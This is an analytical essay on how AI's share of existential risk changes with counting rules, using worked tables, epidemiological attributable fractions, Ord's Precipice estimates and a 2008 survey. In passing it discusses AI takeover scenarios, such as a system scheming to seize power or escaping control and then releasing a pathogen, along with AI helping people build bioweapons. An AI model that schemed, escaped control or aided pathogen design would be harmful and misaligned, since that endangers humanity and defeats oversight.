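# How much of total existential risk is counted as AI risk

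## Why the same disaster can be counted under AI or under something else

Existential risk is the chance of a disaster that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers who estimate it usually break the total down by cause in a table, with separate rows for artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Some disasters have two of these causes, so whoever fills in the table has to choose a row for them. That choice can change AI's share of the total by tens of percentage points, even if the estimated likelihood of each disaster stays the same.

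Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic but none of its members can alter a virus unaided. They have an AI system design the changes, plan the laboratory work and correct their mistakes, and it does everything they ask. They release the pathogen and it kills nearly everyone. An epidemiologist filling in the table would probably record this as an engineered pandemic, since people died of an infection. Someone who studies AI might object that the infection would not have happened without the AI. Both are right about the facts. This kind of misuse is a current concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose signatories warned that the most advanced models, as they improve at tasks such as pathogen design, are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

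A disaster has to meet the definition of an existential catastrophe before it can be counted under AI or any other cause. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic use in 2002. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's later definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would qualify even if nobody died while it took power. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a specified large share of humanity, usually at least 10% (now more than 800 million people) within five years, whether or not the survivors recover.

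Authors who use "catastrophic" without the threshold of 10% of humanity often mean something far smaller. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Covid-19 meets both definitions, but it killed far less than 10% of humanity.

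AI's share (the fraction of total risk that an estimator assigns to AI) depends on whether the total covers global catastrophes or existential ones, even when every disaster has a single cause. A pandemic that kills 15% of humanity and then ends counts only as a global catastrophe, while an AI takeover that leaves most people alive but permanently powerless counts only as an existential one.

Authors who catalogue AI risks mostly put the AI-assisted pandemic on their own list. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, file biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so both count as AI risk. Chin puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first among six catastrophic AI risks, while naming humans as the party that acts. Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* separates AI systems that seize power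 from AI that makes other dangers worse, for instance by making pathogens easier to design or by exposing hidden nuclear launch sites. A commenter proposed moving those dangerous technologies to a branch for risk factors, meaning conditions that raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. Clarke replied that a pathogen which kills everyone is a source of risk in its own right, and admitted that the boundary is fuzzy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go the other way: they leave the pandemic under biological risk and treat AI as a factor that magnifies it. (Ord, in *The Precipice*, also offers a measure of how much a factor adds.)

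Categories also overlap within AI risk. Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks, including "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers harm that people do with AI as a tool, and "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm that could come through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers note in a footnote that an AI-assisted bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, so those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%. This doesn't make any estimate wrong, because several catastrophes of that size could happen in five years and one catastrophe can count under several risks. But the probabilities have no meaningful total, so they can't be used to calculate a share of the whole.

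### Four counting rules

Most published tables follow one of four rules, often without naming it.

Under the **takeover-only rule**, an estimator counts as AI risk only disasters in which AI systems act outside human control. The pandemic above goes under biotechnology because it is a case of misuse, meaning that people deliberately caused harm with AI that did what they asked. An overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, uses the same main division, between risks that arise from human decisions and takeover by a misaligned system. The rule suits someone who wants to know how much danger better control of AI systems could remove.

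The **instrument rule** classifies a disaster by what kills people. If a pathogen kills them, the disaster counts as a pandemic, even if an AI that had escaped all control released the pathogen for its own ends. This is practical because masks and vaccines work the same way whoever started the outbreak. The rule is hard to apply to a permanent dictatorship, which might not kill anyone.

Under the **but-for rule**, AI risk includes every disaster that would not have happened without AI. The name comes from law, where a court may ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The rule covers misuse of AI, wars that AI set off, and disasters caused by technologies that AI brought forward. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* covers the last group, setting out the argument that AI poses an existential risk if it speeds up the development of dangerous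 non-AI technologies and puts them in more hands.

The **even-split rule** divides the risk that needs two causes equally between them, so that the shares add up to 100%.

A hypothetical forecaster considers only AI and biotechnology, and puts total existential risk this century at 8%. She divides the 8 percentage points among four possible disasters, at most one of which can be the existential catastrophe.

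| Disaster | Risk | Takeover-only | Instrument | But-for | Even-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover without a pathogen | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI takeover by means of a pathogen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People use AI to make a pathogen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| People make a pathogen without AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points counted as AI risk | | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| AI's share of the 8 points | | 62.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 68.75% |

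The "Risk" column is the same however the disasters are counted, so the same forecast can yield an AI share of either half or seven-eighths of existential risk. Someone who heard only those two shares would reasonably assume that two forecasters disagreed.

With these two causes, AI's share is never smaller under the but-for rule than under the other rules, and never larger under the instrument rule. The takeover-only share can be larger or smaller than the even-split share. It would be larger if the forecaster thought takeover by pathogen more likely than misuse.

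### When shares add up to more than 100%

The but-for rule also applies to biotechnology. Three of the four disasters need a pathogen, and together they carry 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points, or 50% of the total. AI's but-for share is 87.5%, so the two shares sum to 137.5%.

There is no mistake in either figure. Take AI out of the world and 7 of the 8 points go; take biotechnology out instead and 4 of the 8 go. Each figure describes a different imagined world, and the 3 points that need both causes disappear in both of them. The error comes when somebody adds the two rows and announces a total risk of 11%. That is double-counting: including the same possible disaster under two categories and then adding the categories. The remedy is a basic rule of probability:

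P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the 7 for catastrophes that need AI to the 4 for those that need biotechnology, then subtracting the 3 for those that need both so they aren't counted twice, gives 7 + 4 − 3 = 8.

For extinction, "A and B" can only mean one disaster with two causes, because humanity can die out only once. A global catastrophe can happen twice in a century, so "A and B" also covers an AI disaster in 2050 and an unrelated pandemic in 2080. Subtracting the probability of "A and B" from the sum of the two separate probabilities gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in either case, but it does not show how much of the overlap comes from shared causes.

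Mixing rules in one table is probably the easier error to make, since different specialists often supply different rows. For example, one specialist might fill in the AI row using the instrument rule (4 points), while another fills in the pandemic row using the takeover-only rule and so leaves out any pandemic that a rogue AI starts (2 + 1 = 3 points). The rows then add up to 7. The missing point is takeover using a pathogen, which each specialist left for the other to count.

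Epidemiologists have lived with sums above 100% for a long time. Their attributable fraction is the but-for rule written as a formula:

AF = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] / P(D)

Here P(D) is the probability of a disease in the whole population over some period, and P(D | not exposed) is the probability among people without the exposure under study, such as smoking. If existential catastrophe replaces the disease and AI replaces the exposure, the forecaster's figures give (8 − 1)/8, or 87.5%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains why fractions for different exposures usually add up to more than 100%. A heart attack may require both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Removing either would have prevented it, so it counts in full toward both fractions.

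Real totals can be much higher than 137.5%. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022) list eleven risk factors for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union. Diet and high blood pressure each account for 56% of the burden, high cholesterol for 48% and tobacco for 27%, and all eleven figures add up to 269%. They warn against adding the figures and give a formula for combining them, which multiplies together the fractions of the burden that would remain after removing each factor alone and subtracts the product from 1. For heart disease, the result is about 97%. The formula assumes that the factors act independently, which joint causes do not. In the invented example it gives 1 − (0.125 × 0.5) = 93.75%, although removing AI and biotechnology together would remove all 8 points.

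Some epidemiologists reject attributable fractions that add up to more than 100%. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes the debate, in which defenders of such totals argue that several risk factors can contribute to one case of disease.

Levine has two objections to attributable fractions, and both apply more strongly to AI than to cholesterol. One is that the fraction depends on how broadly the exposure is defined. A broader definition always raises the fraction, provided that the people it newly includes face a higher risk than those it still leaves out. An epidemiologist could count being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report a fraction of 100% without having learned anything. "AI" can be broadened in the same way. If it means frontier models, a laboratory that uses older protein-folding software makes its pathogen without AI. If it means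 any machine learning, the last row of the forecaster's table may shrink towards zero and AI's but-for share may rise towards 100%, even though the danger is the same.

Levine also objects that the fraction describes removing a cause without specifying how it would be removed. Nobody can remove AI from the world and keep everything else the same. If developers instead perfected a filter that stopped every model from helping anyone build a pathogen, that would eliminate at most the 2 points of misuse risk in the example, or 25% of the total, and leave takeover risk unchanged. An official who read "87.5% of existential risk is attributable to AI" as a measure of what AI policy could achieve would be badly misled. Forecasters also have to imagine the world without AI, whereas epidemiologists can compare smokers with people who never smoked.

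### Measuring the overlap and dividing it

The 3 points that need both causes are an interaction term, the part of the risk that exists only because two causes are present together. To find it, a forecaster needs the risk in four versions of the world:

interaction = R(both) − R(AI only) − R(biotechnology only) + R(neither)

In the example, this is 8 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. The last term matters when some background risk would remain without either cause. An asteroid risk of 1 point, for example, would appear in all four terms. Subtracting the two middle terms would remove it twice, so the last term adds it back once.

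A table could give the interaction its own row, with 50% for AI alone, 12.5% for biotechnology alone and 37.5% for the two together. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for deaths from oesophageal cancer. The ordinary attributable fractions for five risk factors, including smoking and alcohol, sum to 115.8%. When the deaths are reapportioned so that combinations are counted separately, the five factors acting singly account for 41.9% of deaths, pairs for 25.1%, and combinations of three or more for under 8%. The remaining 25.4% is left for causes outside the list. The drawback is that such a table gets long. Five causes have 26 possible combinations of two or more, so a table of five existential risks would need 31 entries, too many for most readers to follow.

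The alternative is to split the overlap. For two causes, halving it is simple enough. For any number, the general form is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns jointly among its members. Add the causes to the world one at a time, note how much the risk rises when AI joins, and then average that rise over every possible order. As a formula:

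AI's value = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [R(S with AI) − R(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other causes, including the empty set. Here n is the total number of causes, s is the number in S, and R is the risk when only the named causes are present. Two causes can be added in two orders. If AI is added first, the risk rises by 4, from 0 to 4. If AI is added after biotechnology, the risk rises by 7, from 1 to 8. The average of these increases is 5.5, which is the even-split figure. It lies midway between the instrument figure and the but-for figure because those are the two increases being averaged.

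Epidemiologists reached the same procedure by considering the removal of risk factors. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a sequential attributable fraction as the fall in disease from eliminating one factor after others have already been eliminated, divided by the current amount of disease. Averaging a factor's sequential fractions over every order of elimination gives its average attributable fraction. In any order, the sequential fractions add up to the effect of removing all the factors. The number of orders grows fast with the number of factors. The ten in the paper's stroke data can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Ferguson and colleagues sample orders at random and recommend using at least 1,000.

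Ferguson and colleagues also correct a mistake that forecasters of AI risk could easily make, which is to overlook how changing one cause of harm alters another. Changing someone's diet prevents some strokes directly, but it also lowers their blood pressure, which changes how much is left to treat. Calculations that ignore the second effect can be biased. AI similarly speeds up biology, so the 1 point of risk from "biotechnology only" should describe biotechnology as it would have developed without AI, which may be slower and less dangerous. A forecaster who subtracts only today's AI-assisted plots and leaves the rest of the field unchanged will underestimate AI's contribution.

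Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing causation among factors that act jointly is meaningless. If a pandemic needed both the AI and the pathogen, no experiment would show that the AI caused half of it. That seems right, so the 68.75% from an even split carries less information than 87.5%, which is at least the answer to a definite question about a world without AI. The even split also depends on how many causes are listed. Suppose the 2 points of misuse arise only when states at war turn to biological weapons, and the forecaster adds war to her table. AI's portion of those 2 points falls from a half to a third, and its overall share from 68.75% to about 65%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. An even split does produce shares that add up, which someone may need to draw a pie chart or divide a fixed budget.

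### Causes that something else would have replaced

The worked example assumes that a disaster that used AI could not have happened without it, but this is often doubtful. The group with the altered virus might have hired a trained virologist or waited ten years for easier tools. If a quarter of the misuse risk would have existed anyway, half a point would remain without AI. The but-for figure would then drop from 7 points to 6.5, and AI's share from 87.5% to 81.25%, even though AI took part in just as many disasters as before.

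Epidemiologists distinguish the two ways of counting as excess cases and etiologic cases. Excess cases would not have occurred in the period without the exposure. Etiologic cases are all those the exposure helped cause, including any that some other cause would have produced later. Levine, drawing on work by Sander Greenland and James Robins, notes that an attributable fraction usually understates the etiologic proportion by a wide margin.

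Substitution can also lower biotechnology's share. An AI system capable of taking over the world with a pathogen could perhaps have done it by other means. If so, biotechnology was not necessary, and its but-for share falls from 50% to 37.5%. An estimator who follows the instrument rule would still count that disaster under pandemics.

In the extreme case, either cause would be enough on its own. Suppose an AI false alarm and a reckless general were each about to start the same war on the same day. Removing only one of them would not prevent the war, so the but-for rule assigns it to neither, and the shares sum to less than 100%. The interaction term becomes negative. The Shapley value still gives each cause half.

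For the dangerous technologies that AI Impacts has in mind, whether a disaster counts as AI risk depends on when the forecast ends. Suppose AI brings a weapon forward from 2120 to 2050. In a forecast that stops at 2100, every catastrophe with that weapon counts as one that would not have happened without AI. In a forecast with no end date, the weapon arrives either way, so AI risk includes only the extra danger from its arriving early, when institutions have had less time to prepare. Two tables that both follow the but-for rule can therefore show different amounts of AI risk just because their forecasts end at different dates.

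### Catastrophes that forestall later ones

When an estimator gives each cause of extinction a probability as if it were the only danger, some of that probability covers futures in which another disaster would have caused extinction first. Adding the probabilities therefore overstates the total. With two independent risks of 10% each, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%, not 20%. Removing either risk lowers the total by 9 points, to 10%, so each has an attributable fraction (its but-for share) of 9/19, or about 47%. The two shares sum to about 95%, because removing one risk makes no difference in futures where the other would have caused extinction anyway. The sum can exceed 100% when a catastrophe needs several causes together, because removing any one of them would prevent it.

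The effect is small when each danger has a 10% chance, but it grows as the risks get larger. If each has a 90% chance, the total risk is 99%, and removing one danger still leaves 90%. Each danger's attributable fraction is therefore only 9%, so each seems to account for little of the total, even though either alone would probably be deadly.

Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths studied how people divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one of the study's illustrations, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. In a discussion of the study, Elga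 agreed that the effect is modest when every risk leaves a better than 90% chance of survival. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first adds only 10% more to overall survival than an equal improvement in the second.

The invented forecaster avoids most of this problem because her four disasters are mutually exclusive. But if the risk from AI were removed, the 7% of futures that AI would have ended would continue, and a few of them would suffer a pandemic unrelated to AI. At her level of risk, the correction is less than a tenth of a percentage point. It is too large to ignore for someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, because on that view the low figures for other causes partly reflect how little time they have to occur.

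### Disasters that AI prevents

All the figures so far are gross estimates, which count the risk that AI adds but not any that it removes. AI might reduce other risks by helping to design vaccines, detect outbreaks early or steer a crisis away from war, and a net estimate would subtract these reductions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen allow for such benefits but say that they do not aim to assess the net effect.

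Suppose AI-designed vaccines prevent 1 point of risk from pandemics that people would have caused without AI's help. The world with AI still carries 8 points of risk. The world without it would carry 2 points, the one that exists in both worlds and the one that the vaccines prevented. AI's gross share remains 7/8, or 87.5%, but its net share is (8 − 2)/8, or 75%.

Epidemiology has a formula for each, and *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* compares them. The attributable proportion counts only cases that occurred and would not have occurred without the exposure, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The attributable fraction compares total cases with and without the exposure, so people whom the exposure protected offset people whom it harmed. The fraction is negative when an exposure protects more people than it harms, as with alcohol in Plass and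 colleagues' heart-disease figures (−2%). AI's net share would also be negative if AI prevented more than 7 points of risk in the forecaster's example. It could not then be shown as a slice of total risk, because the total excludes the disasters that AI prevented.

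## Toby Ord's table of risks in The Precipice

In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk with a table of eleven dangers. For each, he gives his best guess of the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that no other single source came close to covering so much. The rows below follow a database of such estimates that Aird (2020) compiled that spring.

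| Cause | Ord's estimate | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
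| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

The "other" anthropogenic (human-caused) risks include dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes carried back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" row covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alike. *Total existential risk* (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that this is usually acceptable because all of these outcomes are so much worse than a flourishing future that the differences between them are minor.

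The 1 in 6 is a forecast that allows for what people will do to protect themselves. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord guessed that the risk would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. He expects the world to react as AI and engineered pandemics, his two largest named risks, come closer. He did not break the 1 in 3 down by cause, so AI's share of it could be higher or lower than in the table.

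### Three totals from the same rows

The eleven rows sum to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3, and Ord's published total is 1 in 6. (Wiblin introduces the 1 in 6 as what the rows come to when added together, which isn't quite right.)

Simple addition is correct if each row gives the chance that this particular danger is the one that ends humanity's prospects. If each row instead treats its danger as the only one, and the dangers are independent, the chances of survival have to be multiplied:

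1 − (0.9 × 0.9667² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 17.8%

The asteroid and stellar rows are too small to affect the result. AI's 10 points are 53% of the sum of the rows, 56% of the total if the risks are independent, or 60% of the published total. These shares differ even though every disaster stays in its original row. AI's share can also be measured by how much total risk would fall without it. If the risks are independent, removing AI would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a drop of 9.1 points, or 51% of the total.

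Rounding could account for the gap between 17.8% and 16.7%. Ord states his estimates as "1 in" some round number, and 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. The plain sum would have rounded to 1 in 5. If the published total could have been rounded from anything between 1 in 5.5 and 1 in 6.5, AI's share of it is between 55% and 65%.

Positive correlation between risks could also lower the total. With only AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3.3%, the chance of at least one is 13.3% if the two never threaten the same future, 13.0% if they are independent, and 10% if every future with a deadly engineered pandemic is also one in which AI would have been fatal. Some positive correlation seems likely, because a world that coordinates badly on one technology will probably coordinate badly on the other, and Ord thinks better international cooperation would reduce existential risk generally.

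When Koehler asked in the interview whether a warmer world would be more vulnerable to pandemics, Ord was sceptical of arguments from "double catastrophes". Two disasters with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, so the combination matters little unless something links them. He then supposed a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply some other risk by ten, and still found it hard to get large numbers. With his own figure for natural pandemics, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points of risk. His argument applies much less well to a pandemic made with AI's help, because AI would make the pandemic easier to create, and the risk from engineered pandemics is hundreds of times larger than the risk from natural ones.

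*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a "red team" exercise, covers the book's chapter on comparing risks. It finds the mathematics Ord uses to combine risks very solid but objects to the inputs, which rest on judgement about unprecedented events. Ord himself warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird thought even this surprisingly precise for such a subject. If the AI estimate alone were a third of its stated size, AI's share of the sum would be 27%, and if it were three times as large, the share would be 77%. The choice between 53% and 60% matters much less than that, but it is easy to say which total a percentage refers to.

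### What "unaligned AI" includes

Ord never says exactly what he means by "unaligned", as far as Aird could find, and the table has no other row for AI. Aird lists five things that the 1 in 10 might cover:

1. AI systems that do not even try to follow their operators' instructions or values, such as a system that schemes to seize power.
2. Systems that do try, but make a catastrophic mistake.
3. Systems that serve their operators faithfully when those operators are malicious or hungry for power.
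4. Systems that carry out the values humanity thinks it has, when those differ from what it truly values or ought to value.
5. Systems with no goals of their own that create danger as a by-product of their intended use, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control, and he says later in the same chapter that he focused on this because he finds it the most plausible route to catastrophe. He also mentions "other threats", among them a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. It is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes these.

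Aird therefore offers three readings. On reading A, all five together add up to about 1 in 10. On reading B, some of them add up to 1 in 10 and the rest are negligible. On reading C, some of them add up to 1 in 10 and the rest are substantial, but Ord did not estimate the rest directly. Aird reasonably doubts B, because Ord's table includes stellar explosions at one in a billion, and Ord is very unlikely to have thought AI misuse less likely than that.

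The interview with Wiblin and colleagues helps to choose between A and C. In it, Ord splits the 10% into a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to remain in charge of its future. Multiplying these gives the full 10%, which leaves nothing for AI less intelligent than humanity and so excludes most of the fifth item and any misuse of weaker systems. The gradual handover fits, since humanity loses control that way too. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence is harder to place, because a human would be in charge but humanity as a whole would not.

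So Reading C looks the most likely, and the AI row comes close to following the takeover-only rule. Other rows may cover the missing items. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship could belong with the dystopian scenarios, but that row totals only 2 percentage points for all five of its dangers. A war caused by AI's effect on nuclear strategy would presumably go under nuclear war, which has 0.1 percentage points.

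Aird's tentative view was that none of the first four items matters more than the other three combined. If that is right and the 1 in 10 covers only the first, the four together would account for at least 20 percentage points. At 20 points, if none of the extra 10 were already counted in another row, the sum would rise to 29% and AI's share of it to 69%. Aird did not do this calculation, and it rests on only an impression, but it shows how much could depend on a definition that Ord left open.

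Critics who replace Ord's numbers with their own have the same problem. Aird's database includes James Fodor's estimates of 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics, published in a response to the book. Aird notes that Fodor's AI figure covers one pathway and omits misuse and competition between powerful AI systems, and that the pandemic figure is for extinction only. Ord's estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, whereas Fodor's is 250 times. Some of that difference must arise because Fodor's AI estimate covers a broader kind of catastrophe than his pandemic estimate.

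### Pandemics and nanotechnology that depend on AI

When Koehler asked why he rated engineered pandemics so much more dangerous than natural ones, Ord pointed to laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous to study them, biological weapons programmes, and terrorist groups or cults that want to kill everyone. All of these involve people using biology, and he did not separate those who have AI's help from those who don't, so an AI-assisted attack counts toward his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics.

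A takeover by an AI system that uses a pathogen is harder to classify. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. If the system had escaped control for good before it released the pathogen, this dating suggests that the escape was the catastrophe and belongs in the AI row. If people could still have stopped the system until the pathogen spread, both causes were at work at the decisive moment, and the date doesn't settle which row the catastrophe belongs in. The 50% × 20% calculation would still count the disaster as AI risk, since it depends only on whether humanity keeps control, not on how humanity loses control.

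Ord seems to count AI-assisted misuse under pandemics and AI takeover under AI, whatever weapon the AI uses. That avoids double-counting, provided he excluded takeovers from his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. Under the but-for rule, part of the pandemic row would move to AI. If half of the engineered-pandemic risk would not exist without AI, AI's share of the 19.0% total rises from 53% to 61%. If all of it depends on AI, the share rises to 70%. Ord does not estimate how much of the pandemic risk depends on AI. He wrote before chatbots could explain laboratory methods, when he could assess the dangers of biotechnology without considering AI.

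AI might bring forward other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology. The main worry is that machines that build things atom by atom could let many more people make dangerous weapons. Ord gives nanotechnology and four other dangers a combined risk of 1 in 50, an average of 0.4% each, which is four times his figure for nuclear war. Aird observed that Ord must therefore consider some of the five far more dangerous than nuclear war, and guessed that these were dystopias and nanotechnology. If AI makes atom-by-atom machines possible before 2120, the but-for rule would count their dangers as AI risk, but Ord's table does not. Moving the entire row to AI would add 2 percentage points to AI risk and about 11 to AI's share of the sum. That is an upper limit, because the row includes microbes from Mars, which would be just as dangerous without AI.

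Nobody can sort the unforeseen risks by cause, because nobody knows what they are. The table gives them the same probability as engineered pandemics, so they affect the total just as much. A technology that no one has imagined yet might well be one that AI invents, so a but-for share from this table will always include a guess about how much of the unforeseen risk depends on AI.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

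Ord measures a risk factor, which makes existential catastrophe likelier without being one, by how much total risk would fall if the factor were at its lowest possible level:

contribution = R(factor at its present level) − R(factor at its minimum)

R is again total existential risk. Ord took the idea from epidemiologists' estimates of how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. A security factor is something that lowers total risk, and it could be as ordinary as better education.

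Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He guesses that guaranteeing a century without one would remove "something like a tenth" of existential risk. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. The nuclear-war row has only 0.1 points, which Ord gets from a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war ends humanity's potential. Even if all those nuclear wars were between great powers, almost 1.6 points of the effect of great-power war must come through other rows. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a world without the threat of great-power war would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

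Adding great-power war to the table as a twelfth row would double-count its 1.7 percentage points, which are already in the rows for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and the other risks. The sum would rise from 19.0% to 20.7% without any new danger. The contributions of several risk factors also may not add up, because eliminating one can leave less risk for eliminating a second to remove. The second step then won't "do what it says on the tin", as Ord put it. He also estimates that climate change poses 0.1 points of risk directly and adds between 0.1 and 1 point indirectly, by straining governments and leaving them less able to deal with AI and pandemics.

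Ord doesn't say how much of the 1.7 points lies in the AI row. It could be a large part, because a government that expects war has a strong reason to build powerful AI quickly and skip precautions. Forecasters have since estimated how much more likely an AI catastrophe becomes after a major war.

The formula also works for AI. Total risk in the world as it is, minus total risk in a world without AI, gives AI's share under the net form of the but-for rule. Ord gives this number for great-power war and climate change but not for AI. His 1 in 10 for AI is only the probability that AI is the direct cause of a catastrophe. The two numbers could differ greatly if AI helps many people make pathogens, or if it turns out to be very good at stopping them.

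Using both direct risk and risk factors as measures makes it easy for people to argue past one another. *A critique of The Precipice* imagines two people choosing a priority. One picks AI for its high probability, and the other picks nuclear war because it could come soon and would leave humanity more exposed to everything else. The critique objects that Ord's book offers both considerations but no way to combine them. Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the numbers were, but comparing the size of the two risks requires the same measure for both, either as direct risks or as risk factors.

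### The 2008 survey

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), published twelve years before Ord's book, has a table that covers many of the same risks. In July 2008, they gave participants at a conference in Oxford an informal questionnaire asking how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answers were as follows.

| Deaths from | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
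|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | not asked | 19% |

The rows overlap by design. Every nuclear war is also a war, so the war row includes the extinction risk in the nuclear row. The eight rows sum to 17.6%, or 16.6% without the nuclear row. There is probably more overlap than that, because a non-nuclear war could hardly exterminate humanity without some other extraordinary weapon, and the obvious candidates, pathogens and nanotechnology, have their own rows. Dropping the general war row and keeping the nuclear one gives 13.6%.

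The median for overall extinction risk was 19%, higher than any of these sums. Double-counting would make the total lower than the sum, as it is in Ord's table. One reason for the higher total is that Sandberg and Bostrom did not mean their list to be complete. Some participants added totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroids and unknown threats. The median of people's totals can also differ from the total of their medians, because the person with the middle answer on AI may not be the person with the middle answer on war. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they advise treating the results with caution.

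AI accounts for 26% of the survey's overall figure, or 37% of the sum without the general war row, well below the 53% to 60% in Ord's table. This is partly because Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is twice the median participant's, but the tables also measure different things. The survey's last column covers only extinction, so it would not count a takeover that left people alive and powerless. The 2008 survey also gave nanotechnology 5.5 percentage points, while Ord's table gives 2 points to nanotechnology and four other dangers combined. Under the but-for rule, a participant who thought molecular nanotechnology would arrive this century only if superintelligent AI designed it could have moved all 5.5 points to AI, raising AI's share to 55%, about the same as Ord's.

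AI's share of the risk depends heavily on the severity of the catastrophe. In the middle column, participants rated war six times as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but they rated AI slightly more likely than war to cause extinction. They gave AI 5% for both outcomes, perhaps because they thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

### Ord's update in 2024

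In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of his risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen, since emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered and the most extreme estimates of warming had become less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with a new arms race in prospect. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

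The two risks with a clear direction hardly affect AI's share. Tripling nuclear risk would lower AI's share of the sum from 52.7% to 52.1%, while tripling pandemic risk would lower it to 39%. A modest change in one of the risks that Ord called mixed would therefore matter far more.

Ord's later account of AI did change what the row describes. The central scenario in *The Precipice* was an agent that pursues its own goals against human resistance, modelled on the game-playing systems of the late 2010s. He later pointed out that language models are not inherently agents, so that scenario doesn't directly apply to them, though he expected people to build powerful agents out of them. AI systems now routinely work as agents, so the old description again fits better than it did when he spoke.

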